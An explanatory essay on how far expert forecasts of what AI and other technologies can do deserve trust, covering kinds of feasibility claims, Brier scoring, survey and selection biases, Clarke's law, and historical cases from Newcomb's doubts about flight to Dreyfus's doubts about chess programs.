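# How reliable are experts on what AI and other technologies can do, and when?

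## What is a claim of feasibility, and how can it be scored?

Governments, companies and investors regularly ask specialists what a technology will be able to do. A feasibility claim is a statement that something can be achieved, with or without a date. An impossibility claim is a statement that it cannot be achieved, either at all or by some named method. A timing forecast gives a date for the achievement, or a probability that it will have happened by a given date. Specialists have made all three kinds of claim about artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s, and people now plan laws, careers and very large investments around them.

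How much trust claims of feasibility deserve depends on how earlier ones turned out. That record is hard to interpret, partly because people use the same words for claims of quite different strength, and partly because some claims can be checked much sooner than others.

### Four kinds of claim

Take the statement "a machine can drive a car". It has at least four meanings.

The weakest claim of feasibility about driving is that a machine could do it in principle. People drive with eyes, a brain and some practice, and no known law of physics limits that ability to living things. Someone could correctly believe this without knowing how to build such a machine.

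A stronger claim is that driving is feasible, meaning that some well-resourced group could build the machine with its existing means if it chose to try. The World Economic Forum (2025) considers this already shown, because companies run robotaxis (driverless taxis) on a large scale in selected American and Chinese cities.

Another kind of claim is that somebody will do something by a date, for instance that paying passengers will ride without a driver in a given city before the end of 2030. This requires the technology to be feasible, but a company also has to want to do it, find the money, obtain permission and finish on time.

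The last meaning is wide use. Driving shows how much the four meanings can differ. Goldman Sachs counted more than 1,500 commercial robotaxis in five US cities when they held less than 1% of the country's rideshare market, and expected their share to reach about 8% by 2030. Forecasts of wide use also differ enormously from one another. In 2017, Automotive Fleet reported a San Francisco firm's prediction that self-driving cars would account for 95% of all car miles by 2030. S&P Global Mobility (2025) expects autonomous vehicles to make up about 0.5% of US sales in 2035. Miles and sales are different measures, but that difference can't explain so large a gap. Forecasters disagree about cost, regulation and public trust, and knowing that a car can drive itself does little to settle those questions.

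The four claims imply one another in only one direction. If driverless cars are in wide use, somebody has built them. If somebody has built them, they are feasible, and whatever is feasible is possible in principle. A person who hears "it is possible" and concludes "it will be on the roads in five years" has added three claims that the speaker may not have meant to make.

The description of the task matters as much as the kind of claim. Engineers distinguish a car that drives itself within limits, such as a mapped district (Level 4 on the industry's scale), from a car that can drive itself anywhere a human driver can (Level 5). The robotaxis now on the road are evidence that Level 4 is feasible, but they leave open whether Level 5 is. An analyst at S&P Global Mobility said Level 5 is "simply not going to happen anytime soon". Two experts can therefore disagree about whether "self-driving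 cars" exist while agreeing on every fact about the cars.

### What "feasible" means in the surveys

The largest body of expert forecasts about AI comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. Its questions concern feasibility. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines a task as feasible when "one of the best resourced labs could implement it" within a year, and tells respondents to "ignore the question of whether they [the labs] would choose to."

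This wording removes most of what makes the third and fourth kinds of claim uncertain. A respondent who must say when AI will be able to fold laundry doesn't have to guess whether any laboratory will work on it. The same holds for the survey's most ambitious milestone, high-level machine intelligence, which is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers added the reminder "Think feasibility, not adoption" to that question and repeated it when they asked about whole occupations, such as truck driving. Some respondents may still have had adoption in mind. Grace and colleagues list this as one possible reason that answers about occupations were hard to reconcile with answers about tasks.

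A definition of this sort gives respondents a clear question, but their answers are hard to check. Levermore (2023), who compared the 2016 survey with later events, notes that "has happened" implies "feasible", but "feasible" does not imply "has happened". If a company runs a driverless taxi, driverless taxis are clearly feasible, but if no company runs one, they may or may not be. Companies may have chosen not to build one because the market is small or they have legal concerns, or a laboratory may have built one without announcing it.

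Levermore used public demonstrations as a proxy for feasibility. Since "feasible" allows a laboratory up to a year of work, he gave each forecast an extra year before checking for a demonstration. He acknowledges that this probably undercounts what laboratories could do. An undercount makes the experts look more optimistic than they were.

### From an opinion to a score

Most public statements about technology are too vague to score as right or wrong. No calendar year would refute "not anytime soon", for example. Words for likelihood are little more precise. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The US joint chiefs of staff put the odds of success at roughly 30% and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". By one account, Kennedy thought they meant considerably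 better odds. In research the paper cites, people interpreted "possible" so differently that the middle half of their estimates spanned as much as 43 percentage points.

A forecast that someone can score needs a number and a question with a definite answer. Forecasters say a question resolves when events settle it, and organisers of forecasting contests put much of their effort into wording questions that will resolve cleanly. On Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, a question has to specify beforehand which outcomes count. At the end of 2025, according to S&P Global Mobility, Tesla was charging for rides in Austin in cars that still relied on a safety monitor, and in California it offered a "charter" service with a driver. Whether Tesla counts as having had a robotaxi service in 2025 depends on whether the question mentions the monitor. Even careful judges have trouble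 with questions written years earlier. Levermore decided that 10 of the survey's 32 narrow tasks had been achieved by February 2023, but his 90% range for the right count ran from 7 to 15.

If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, that does not prove the forecaster made a mistake, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Assessing forecasts between those extremes requires looking at many of them together.

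One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. A few dozen questions are too few to reliably distinguish a forecaster whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time from one whose 70% predictions come true 60% of the time.

Calibration is also too easy to achieve. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to a person deciding about an umbrella. A good forecaster must in addition give high probabilities to the days on which it does rain and low ones to the rest. The Brier score, which takes its name from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, captures both qualities in one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event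 happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is each stated probability and *o* is each outcome. A lower score is better. Forecasts made with complete certainty score 0 if they are all right and 1 if they are all wrong. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, because the gap between *p* and *o* is always 0.5. Picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33.

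In a simple example of scoring, a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 that a driverless taxi service will open in one city by the end of the year, 0.3 for a second city and 0.1 for a third. Services open in the first and third cities.

| City | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1 | 0.81 |

The average is (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.81)/3 = 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone would get by saying 50% all three times. The forecaster leaned the right way on two of the three forecasts, but the one confident miss outweighed both successes. If the third forecast had been 0.3 instead of 0.1, the score would have been 0.21.

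Squaring the error removes the incentive for forecasters to misstate their beliefs. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that the scoring systems of the day tempted weather forecasters to game them by announcing something other than what they believed. Under the squared score, a forecaster who believes the probability is *q* and states *p* can expect a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. For example, a forecaster who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, but 0.30 by saying 100% to sound decisive.

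Brier's own illustration used ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21, and the actual forecasts scored about 0.10, so the forecaster could tell wet days from dry ones. (Brier added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure; the original paper gives 0.42 and 0.19.)

Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. If one in twenty events on a list happens, a forecaster who gives each one a 5% chance scores about 0.05 without knowing anything about any of them. A Brier score is evidence of skill only when compared with the score of another forecaster, or of a simple rule, on the same questions.

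### Experts and superforecasters

Studies define "expert" in different ways. The 2023 AI Impacts survey counted anyone who had published in the previous year at one of six leading outlets for AI research. The organisers wrote to every such author they could reach, around 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15% according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. These people are experts in building AI, but Grace and colleagues point out that they may have no particular skill at forecasting, or knowledge of the non-technical factors that also affect progress.

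Other projects define experts more broadly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), that includes economists as well as computer scientists. In the late summer of 2025, 277 experts answered one round of its questions: 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people who worked in industry (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). A headline about "what AI experts think" may be based on either kind of sample.

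Superforecasters are chosen by their scores. Between 2011 and 2015 a research agency of the US intelligence community paid five university teams to compete at predicting geopolitical events, and judged them by Brier score. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, gathered over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 questions, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. At the end of each year it labelled the top 2% superforecasters and had them work together. Mellers and colleagues report that they stayed accurate across hundreds of questions, year after year. If their success had been luck, they should have fallen back towards the average the following year.

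The tournaments established this skill on questions that were mostly political and mostly short-range. They did not show whether it carries over to a technology ten or thirty years away, and Levermore found no evidence either way on whether good short-term forecasters are also good long-term ones. Many studies therefore put the same question to both experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave even odds of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the general public by 2037.

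### Why some claims come due before others

Scoring claims about technology is complicated because not all of them can be judged at a set time. Whether a claim can be depends on its form.

| Claim | What would prove it right | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Driverless taxis will run here by 2030" | The taxis run by 2030 | 2030 ends without them |
| "Driverless taxis will not run here by 2030" | 2030 ends without them | The taxis run by 2030 |
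| "A machine can drive as well as a person" | Someone builds one | Nothing short of a proof |
| "No machine can drive as well as a person" | Nothing short of a proof | Someone builds one |

Events can confirm an undated claim that something can be done, but they can never refute it, because its defender can always ask for more time. The reverse is true of an undated claim that something cannot be done, since years without success don't rule out success later. Mathematics and physics sometimes supply a proof of impossibility, but most claims about what AI cannot do have no such proof. A tally of undated claims that events have settled will therefore contain only correct claims of "can" and mistaken claims of "cannot", regardless of how good the speakers' judgment was.

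Dated forecasts have a subtler version of the same problem. Suppose that in 2015 one person predicts a machine will arrive in 2020, another predicts 2040, and it eventually arrives in 2030. Both forecasts are off by ten years. But in 2026 only the first can be shown to be wrong, because nobody can tell that the second is too late until the machine arrives.

The delay factor, which is the time something took divided by the time predicted for it, has the same limitation. For these two forecasts it will be 15/5 = 3 and 15/25 = 0.6, but nobody can calculate either before 2030. A study of delay factors that looks only at finished projects leaves out those that are overdue and still unfinished.

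Lists of failed AI predictions have the same bias. Keenable's web page *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, which is more useful as an example of such a list than as evidence, names 23 people who made falsifiable claims about AI between 1950 and 2025. All but one were too optimistic. The page includes only failed predictions whose deadlines had passed by August 2026, so almost all of them were bound to be too optimistic. The exception is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom the page lists for doubting that computers could play competent chess, and who lost to a chess program in 1967. A forecast that is too pessimistic can be shown to be wrong only when the technology arrives, as it did here. The other 22 may well belong to a profession that habitually expects things too soon, but the list isn't good evidence of that, because a list built this way would look much the same if they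 didn't.

The record is also biased toward early dates by who makes public predictions and which predictions collectors include. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor over whether a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for human in conversation, by 2029. An early collection of AI predictions included Kurzweil's "yes" but left out Kapor's "no". People who expect human-level AI within a decade also have more reason to write a book about it than people who expect it in a century, and optimists are more likely to join the field. AI Impacts very roughly estimates that the median date from public statements is earlier than the median from surveys, by less than a decade.

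Selection can also bias results in the opposite direction, making forecasters seem to have expected too few events. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, studied questions of the form "will this happen by a certain date?", which can resolve "yes" at any moment but "no" only when the date arrives. A sample of resolved questions therefore includes events that happened early but leaves out questions that are still pending, which inflates the share that resolved "yes". In Lehmann's simulation, even a forecaster who knew every probability exactly looked biased until the last deadline had passed. In data from Metaculus, only 35 of 2,018 events had resolved ahead of a deadline that was still in the future, but including them raised the observed frequency of events by about 1.5 percentage points.

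Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, explain the same problem with a time traveller. If a visitor from 2035 asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040, and promises to mark the answer immediately, the answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2040. The researchers found that questions that give away their answers in this way made up at least 3.8% of one published set of forecasting questions and at least 10% of another.

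Counting only missed deadlines thus makes forecasters look too hasty, while counting only the questions that happened to resolve makes them look too cautious. To avoid both biases, evaluators can fix the set of forecasts before the outcomes are known and score every forecast whose deadline has passed. Lehmann recommends also asking for a probability for each year, not just for one distant date, so that part of a thirty-year forecast can be checked after five years. The AI Impacts surveys come close to this by asking each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, and some of those years have already passed.

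## Why might "it can be done" deserve more trust than "it cannot be done"?

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed that a "distinguished but elderly scientist" is "almost certainly right" when he says something is possible and "very probably wrong" when he says it is impossible.

Clarke called this "Clarke's Law". It became his first law after he added two more, the last of them in the book's 1973 edition, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws*. Later versions vary slightly in wording but not in meaning. Jeremy Bernstein's *New Yorker* profile of Clarke (1969), for example, has "elderly but distinguished". Clarke jokingly defined "elderly" as over thirty in physics, mathematics and astronautics.

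Clarke thought that experts who wrongly call something impossible make one of two errors. A "failure of nerve" is having all the relevant facts but being unable to accept where they lead (chapter reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions*, 2017). A "failure of imagination" is reasoning correctly from the known facts but not allowing for a vital fact that nobody has discovered (next chapter, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke*). Clarke's example of the second is the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never know what stars are made of. Astronomers later found out with the spectroscope, which spreads starlight into its colours and shows which elements are present. Clarke blamed Comte only for ruling out any such method, not for failing to imagine the spectroscope.

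### The argument behind the law

Clarke presented his law as a "fact of observation", and explained it by saying that too much knowledge can clog the imagination. There is also a logical argument for trusting "can" more than "cannot", which does not depend on anybody's age or character:

1. Something can be done if at least one method works.
2. An expert who knows a working method therefore has all the evidence that "it can be done" requires, however many other methods fail.
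3. Something cannot be done only if every method fails, including methods nobody has thought of.
4. Experts know existing methods far better than undiscovered ones.
5. An expert's evidence can therefore cover the whole of a "can", but usually covers only part of a "cannot".

"It can be done" means that at least one method works, while "it cannot be done" means that every method fails.

Suppose an expert correctly gives each of ten independent methods a 10% chance of working. Each one will probably fail, but the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so "it cannot be done" is probably wrong.

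The same arithmetic can also weaken "it can be done". Experts often say that something can be done when they have only a plan for doing it. If the plan has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of working, the whole plan again has about a 35% chance. The second premise applies to people who know a working method, and someone with a promising plan doesn't know one yet. In practice, neither methods nor steps are fully independent. One shared obstacle may make all ten methods fail, so "it cannot be done" is safer than the calculation suggests.

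The argument is also limited because it concerns how hard each claim is to establish, not how often such claims are true. If most proposed machines would not work, an expert who rejects them all without studying them will usually be right.

### Theorems and physical laws

The third premise makes "it cannot be done" look almost impossible to justify, because nobody can inspect a method that nobody has thought of. Only some grounds for an impossibility claim avoid this difficulty.

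| Ground for "it cannot be done" | Does it cover undiscovered methods? | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem or physical law forbids it | Yes, if the theorem or law really applies to the task | The halting problem; perpetual motion |
| Known methods cannot do it | No | Flying machines in 1903; atomic power in 1933 |
| It would cost too much | No, and costs change | Passenger flights across the Atlantic in aviation's first years |
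| Nobody knows how | No | Intercontinental rockets in 1945 |

The halting problem shows how a proof can cover methods that nobody has invented. The problem is to write a program, H, that can take any program and its input and always determine correctly whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program can exist. In a common version of the proof, someone who had H could use it to build another program, D. Given the text of any program, D uses H to predict what that program would do with its own text as input. If H predicts that the program will stop, D runs for ever, and if H predicts that it will run for ever, D stops. When D is given its own text, H's prediction about D is therefore wrong. The proof doesn't depend on how H works, so it applies even to programs that people will write in a thousand years, including any AI system that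 runs on a computer.

An impossibility theorem rules out only what it states. A program can tell whether many particular programs will stop, though none can do so correctly for all programs. Similarly, mathematicians have proved that a compass and an unmarked ruler aren't enough to trisect every angle, but two marks on the ruler make it possible.

Physical laws are slightly weaker grounds for saying something cannot be done, because they rest on experiments and physicists might one day find an exception. A perpetual motion machine, which would do work forever without a source of energy, would have to create energy or turn heat completely into work with no other effect. The laws of thermodynamics forbid both, whatever the machine's design. Even Clarke, while mocking the engineers who dismissed Edison's electric light, set perpetual motion apart as a "wild-and-woolly dream".

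People can also misapply a sound physical law. In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth's gravity, and that a gram of nitroglycerine, which he called the most violent explosive, supplies less than 1,500. He concluded that shooting at the Moon was "basically impossible". Clarke points out that the fuel does not have to escape, because a rocket can burn most of it near the Earth and pass the energy to a much smaller payload. Bickerton's figures therefore show only that each pound of payload needs at least ten pounds of nitroglycerine.

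The Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell made a similar mistake in 1941. He calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off for every pound it carried to the Moon and back. Clarke put the right figure at roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was correct, but he had assumed a wasteful route and such slow acceleration that the rocket would burn most of its fuel fighting gravity. Both men appealed to physics, but each man's assumption about the method made the task look impossible.

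### Newcomb on flight

Simon Newcomb, an eminent American astronomer, published "The Outlook for the Flying-Machine" in the *Independent*, a New York weekly, on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew.

In an essay he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields of Popular Science* (1906), Simon Newcomb considered it as well demonstrated as any physical fact can be that "no possible combination of known substances", machinery and forces could make a practicable machine for flying long distances. Clarke quotes this sentence almost correctly. Its usual date of 1903 is less certain, since Newcomb explains in the preface that parts of the essay came from another magazine, *McClure's*. A less careful statement often attributed to him, that heavier-than-air flight is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", has no known source, according to Today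 in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes*.

The word "known" limits this claim to existing means. Newcomb allowed that people might fly if they discovered a material a hundred times as strong as steel, together with a new kind of force, or a way to reverse gravity. He even thought the twentieth century might reveal natural forces that would carry people between continents faster than a bird.

Newcomb was wrong even about what existing technology could do. The Wrights used wood, cloth and a petrol engine. Their longest flight in 1903 covered only 852 feet, but Wilbur Wright flew 24 miles in October 1905, so Newcomb's claim was already false when his book came out.

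Newcomb's main argument was geometrical. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold, because weight depends on volume, but increases its wing area only fourfold. Each doubling therefore halves the ratio of wing area to weight. Newcomb imagined a machine that could fit in a watch case and fly around a room carrying a button, but he doubted that any enlargement of it could carry a man.

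The geometry is correct, but it applies only to an inventor who enlarges a machine without changing its design. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that an inventor could avoid the problem with a different design that in effect combined many small machines, and Newcomb agreed that this was "quite true". But he asked how anyone would combine the machines' forces, and treated the lack of an answer as a serious obstacle. He also argued that a machine held up by its speed could never stop safely, because no inventor had yet shown on paper how to land one. His "demonstration" mixed a real law about one way of building with several problems that nobody he knew of had yet solved.

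Clarke classed this as a failure of nerve, because earlier writers on aeronautics had already published the basic facts. He added that when Newcomb heard of the Wrights' success, he declared that no aeroplane could carry a passenger as well as a pilot. Clarke gave no source for that story.

### Rutherford and Szilard on atomic energy

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester on 11 September 1933. According to the next day's *Times*, he said that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was "talking moonshine". Press reports of the speech differ. Today in Science History's *Sir Ernest Rutherford Quotes* has him calling the energy from breaking atoms "a very poor kind of thing". *Splitting the Atom* (Ashburton Guardian, 1933), a cable printed in a New Zealand newspaper,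 reported that experiments had proved the hope of atomic energy to be moonshine.

How wrong Rutherford was depends on which account of his words is accurate. In the *Times* version, which the physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes at length, he was discussing protons fired at atoms by a new accelerator, and said that "on the average" nobody could expect to obtain energy "in this way". That was sound, because protons and nuclei both carry positive charge and repel each other, so very few protons hit a nucleus. Those few may release more energy than they brought, but the energy of all the others is wasted. A 1939 biography gives a broader version, which events later refuted, in which Rutherford thought people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercial scale.

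Rutherford may not have meant either of them. The historian John Jenkin, whom *Advent calendar #23* also quotes, argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately played this down because he feared a terrible new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says he feared that people would release the energy before they had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, we can't use Rutherford's famous mistaken "cannot" to assess his judgment.

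Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, read the *Times* report in London. He later said that experts' pronouncements that something cannot be done "have always irritated me" (quoted in Priceonomics). The answer came to him as he waited to cross a street. Jardine notes in *A Point of View*, a BBC essay, that Szilard told the story in two versions, one dating the idea to 12 September and the other to early October.

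Szilard's idea depended on neutrons, which physicists had discovered only the year before. A neutron has no charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could produce four, the four could produce eight, and so on. After about 81 doublings there would be as many neutrons as there are atoms in a kilogram of uranium. Nobody would have to use energy to aim a separate particle at each atom, the requirement that had made Rutherford's method hopeless.

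But Szilard did not know of an element that behaved in this way. He suspected beryllium, which proved useless, and his 1934 patent application described reactions that would not have worked. The element he needed was uranium, but chemists did not discover that neutrons could split it until the end of 1938. A chain reaction worked on the first attempt, on 2 December 1942, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*. Szilard was right that there might be a method Rutherford had not discussed. If no suitable element had existed, few people would now remember Szilard's patent or count Rutherford's remark as a mistake.

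The physicist Enrico Fermi eventually gave a more useful answer, one that left room for undiscovered facts. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, he first dismissed the chain reaction with "Nuts!". When pressed to explain, he called it a "remote possibility" and then put the chance at 10%.

### Cost and ignorance

Experts who say something would cost too much usually have a particular design in mind. A few years after the first aeroplanes flew, the astronomer William H. Pickering wrote that even if a machine could cross the Atlantic with one or two passengers, only someone rich enough to own a yacht could afford the trip. He also argued that aeroplanes would never be fast. The power needed to push through air grows as the cube of the speed, so if 30 horsepower gave 40 miles an hour, reaching 100 would take 30 × (100/40)³, or about 470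 horsepower. His calculation is correct for an aeroplane of fixed shape, but designers changed the shape and built far better engines. By the time Pickering died in 1938, aeroplanes were flying at 400 miles an hour.

Cost can still delay a technology for a long time. The English mathematician Charles Babbage worked out the principles of an automatic computer in the early nineteenth century and spent £17,000 of government money on his machines. He never finished the computer, because no workshop of the time could make its gears precisely enough. After Babbage's death, a biographer wrote that the computer would "doubtless" remain a theoretical possibility for ever. That was wrong, but engineers did not build automatic computers until the 1940s.

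Experts can be right that nobody knows how to do something, but that is very little evidence about whether someone will later work it out. Vannevar Bush, who directed American scientific research during the Second World War, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible for many years". He doubted that "anyone in the world" knew how to build one, and concluded that "we can leave that out of our thinking". The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental rocket in August 1957. Clarke treats this episode as the greatest failure of nerve in history. Bush's forecast is hard to call wrong, because twelve years could count as "many". His mistake was to advise ignoring such rockets, since a twelve-year development time is a good reason to start thinking about them.

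### The cases that nobody collects

Clarke wrote that it is instructive to see where prophets have succeeded and "even more instructive to see where they have failed", and he chose his examples accordingly. He describes many scientists who wrongly said "cannot" but doesn't count those who said it and were right, so his chapters provide no evidence about how often "cannot" is wrong. He also doesn't compare these scientists with younger or less distinguished ones, which he would need to do to support his law if age or fame is meant to matter.

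Correct claims that something is impossible seldom make good stories. In 1775 the French Royal Academy of Sciences decided to stop examining proposals for squaring the circle, which means using a ruler and compass to construct a square with exactly the same area as a circle (Jacob 2005, *The Banning of Circle Squaring by the French Royal Academy*). The decision also covered doubling the cube, trisecting the angle and perpetual motion machines, according to a passage by the mathematician E. W. Hobson on Quotewise. The Academy was right about all four. Yet mathematicians did not prove the cube and angle problems impossible until 1837, or the circle problem until 1882, and physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the mid-nineteenth century. In 1775 the Academy was relying largely on a long record of failure, which is usually weak evidence that something is impossible.

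An undated claim that something can be done is also too easy to get right, since events can never refute it. The thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon wrote that people could build flying machines in which a man sits and beats the air with artificial wings, like a bird. Clarke generously declared that everything in the passage had come true, although the aeroplane took more than six hundred years to arrive and does not beat its wings.

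Clarke went further and argued that anything theoretically possible "will be achieved in practice" if people want it enough. No outcome could count against this claim either, because if nobody ever builds the thing, a believer can reply that people did not want it enough.

Some claims that "it can be done" have failed once scientists made them specific enough to test. In March 1989 Martin Fleischmann, a 61-year-old Fellow of the Royal Society, and his colleague Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a tabletop apparatus. By Clarke's law, people should have believed Fleischmann. Other laboratories could not reliably reproduce the result, and in 2000 an American court upheld the refusal of a patent for a cold fusion process. This refuted only the claim to have a working method, so someone could still maintain that cold fusion is possible by a method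 nobody has found.

Fusion is certainly possible, since it powers the Sun, and in 2022 an American laboratory got more energy from a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it. But no fusion plant sells electricity today. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that somebody would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, and Clarke also expected machines that would fuse hydrogen on an industrial scale. Bhabha's date was wrong, but whether commercial fusion is feasible is still an open question.

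### Asimov's corollary

Clarke's friend Isaac Asimov, a fellow science-fiction writer, accepted the law but proposed an exception in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* in February 1977. If distinguished but elderly scientists denounce an idea and the public rallies to it "with great fervor and emotion", the scientists are "after all, probably right". He argued, in a part of the essay reprinted in the blog post *Asimov's Corollary* (2025), that people believe what comforts them and that a widely shared wish to believe something creates social pressure that is hard to resist. Popularity of that kind is not evidence that an idea works.

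Asimov's exception gives the right answer for perpetual motion, which has attracted enthusiasts for centuries, but it would have given the wrong one for air travel. Pickering was arguing against "the popular mind", which pictured giant machines carrying crowds of passengers over the Atlantic, and the public turned out to be right. Neither Asimov nor Clarke based his rule on a count of cases.

### A table of 200 technologies

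A collection of famous mistakes can make experts seem to follow Clarke's law even when they don't. Suppose experts judge whether 200 proposed technologies can be built, and somebody checks fifty years later which of them exist. People remember only some of the verdicts, mainly those about technologies that now exist.

| Verdict and outcome | All cases | Remembered cases |
|---|---|---|
| "Can", and someone built it | 50 | 20 |
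| "Can", but nobody built it | 30 | 3 |
| "Cannot", but someone built it | 12 | 10 |
| "Cannot", and nobody built it | 108 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 35 |

Among the remembered cases, "can" was right 20 times out of 23 (87%) and "cannot" was wrong 10 times out of 12 (83%), which closely matches Clarke's law. But in the full count, "can" was right 50 times out of 80 (63%) and "cannot" was right 108 times out of 120 (90%), so "cannot" was more reliable.

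Suppose instead that someone had built 60 of the 120 technologies that experts called impossible. "Cannot" would be right half the time, and "can" would be the safer verdict, though by only 13 percentage points. If people remembered cases at the same rates as before, they would recall about 50 mistaken verdicts of "cannot" and one correct one. A reader of anecdotes would get much the same impression in both cases, although "cannot" was right 90% of the time in the first and 50% in the second.

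The full count is also flawed, because it treats every technology that nobody built as impossible. Suppose that 30 of the 108 unbuilt technologies in the table that were rejected, and 15 of the 30 that were approved, were feasible but nobody wanted to pay for them. Then "can" was right 65 times out of 80 (81%) and "cannot" only 78 times out of 120 (65%), which gives the advantage back to "can". Anyone who counts real forecasts has to decide how to treat such cases, and the decision can change the answer.

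By the original count, someone who knew nothing and rejected all 200 proposals would have been right 69% of the time, so the experts' 90% accuracy when they said "cannot" was partly due to most proposals failing. Before hearing an expert, a reader should have given each technology a 31% chance of existing within fifty years. A "can" should have raised that to 63%, and a "cannot" should have lowered it to 10%. Both verdicts were therefore informative, but a reader who followed Clarke's law would have ignored the "cannot".

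## What became of claims that AI could not do something?

There are also famous claims that AI could not do something. Like Clarke's examples, they can show what the sceptics based their claims on and whether those reasons held up, but not how often sceptics are wrong.

Sceptics make three kinds of claim that are easy to confuse. "No computer will ever translate a novel" is a claim about AI in general. "A program that only predicts the next word can't plan" is about one method, and engineers may get round the limit by changing the program without proving the sceptic wrong. "It doesn't really understand" may not be a prediction about performance. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room, following written instructions to produce perfect Chinese answers without knowing any Chinese. He concluded that a computer running a program would not understand either. Armstrong,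 Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, point out that Searle put no limit on what such a machine could do, so a test score can't settle whether it understands.

### Dreyfus on chess and language

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reviewed progress in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the American research institute RAND, and wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess." This was a fair description of chess programs in 1965. A ten-year-old novice had needed only 35 moves to beat the program that Simon helped to write.

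Dreyfus accepted that a computer could in principle calculate every possible chess game, but he argued that programs which judge positions by rules of thumb would reach a limit that was "a matter of principle". To decide whether a piece is in danger, a program must consider who is ahead, who is attacking and whether a forced mate is coming, and some of those judgements depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus thought a program would have to stop this circular reasoning at an arbitrary point and play crudely, or continue it for ever.

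A chess program beat the AI critic Hubert Dreyfus in 1967, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue judged each position more crudely than a grandmaster would, but it made up for this by examining about 200 million positions a second, which let it look further ahead.

Dreyfus's larger claim was about everyday thinking. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas and called one "totally intractable" for digital computers. That area included understanding language in context, recognising varied or distorted patterns, and solving problems that are not clearly defined. His example was betting on horses. A program can consider a horse's age, jockey and past performance, but the result may depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. People keep countless such facts at the edge of their attention.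 Dreyfus argued that a computer would have to examine each one explicitly and would never finish. He concluded that "the boundary is near" and that intelligent machines would have to be "non-digital automata".

Armstrong and colleagues found much of what Dreyfus wrote in 1965 astonishingly far-sighted for an outsider. He predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, and correctly identified ambiguity and context as the reasons. They think he went wrong by making his predictions too extreme. By 2014 digital computers could translate most passages understandably, and language models now handle ambiguous everyday prose.

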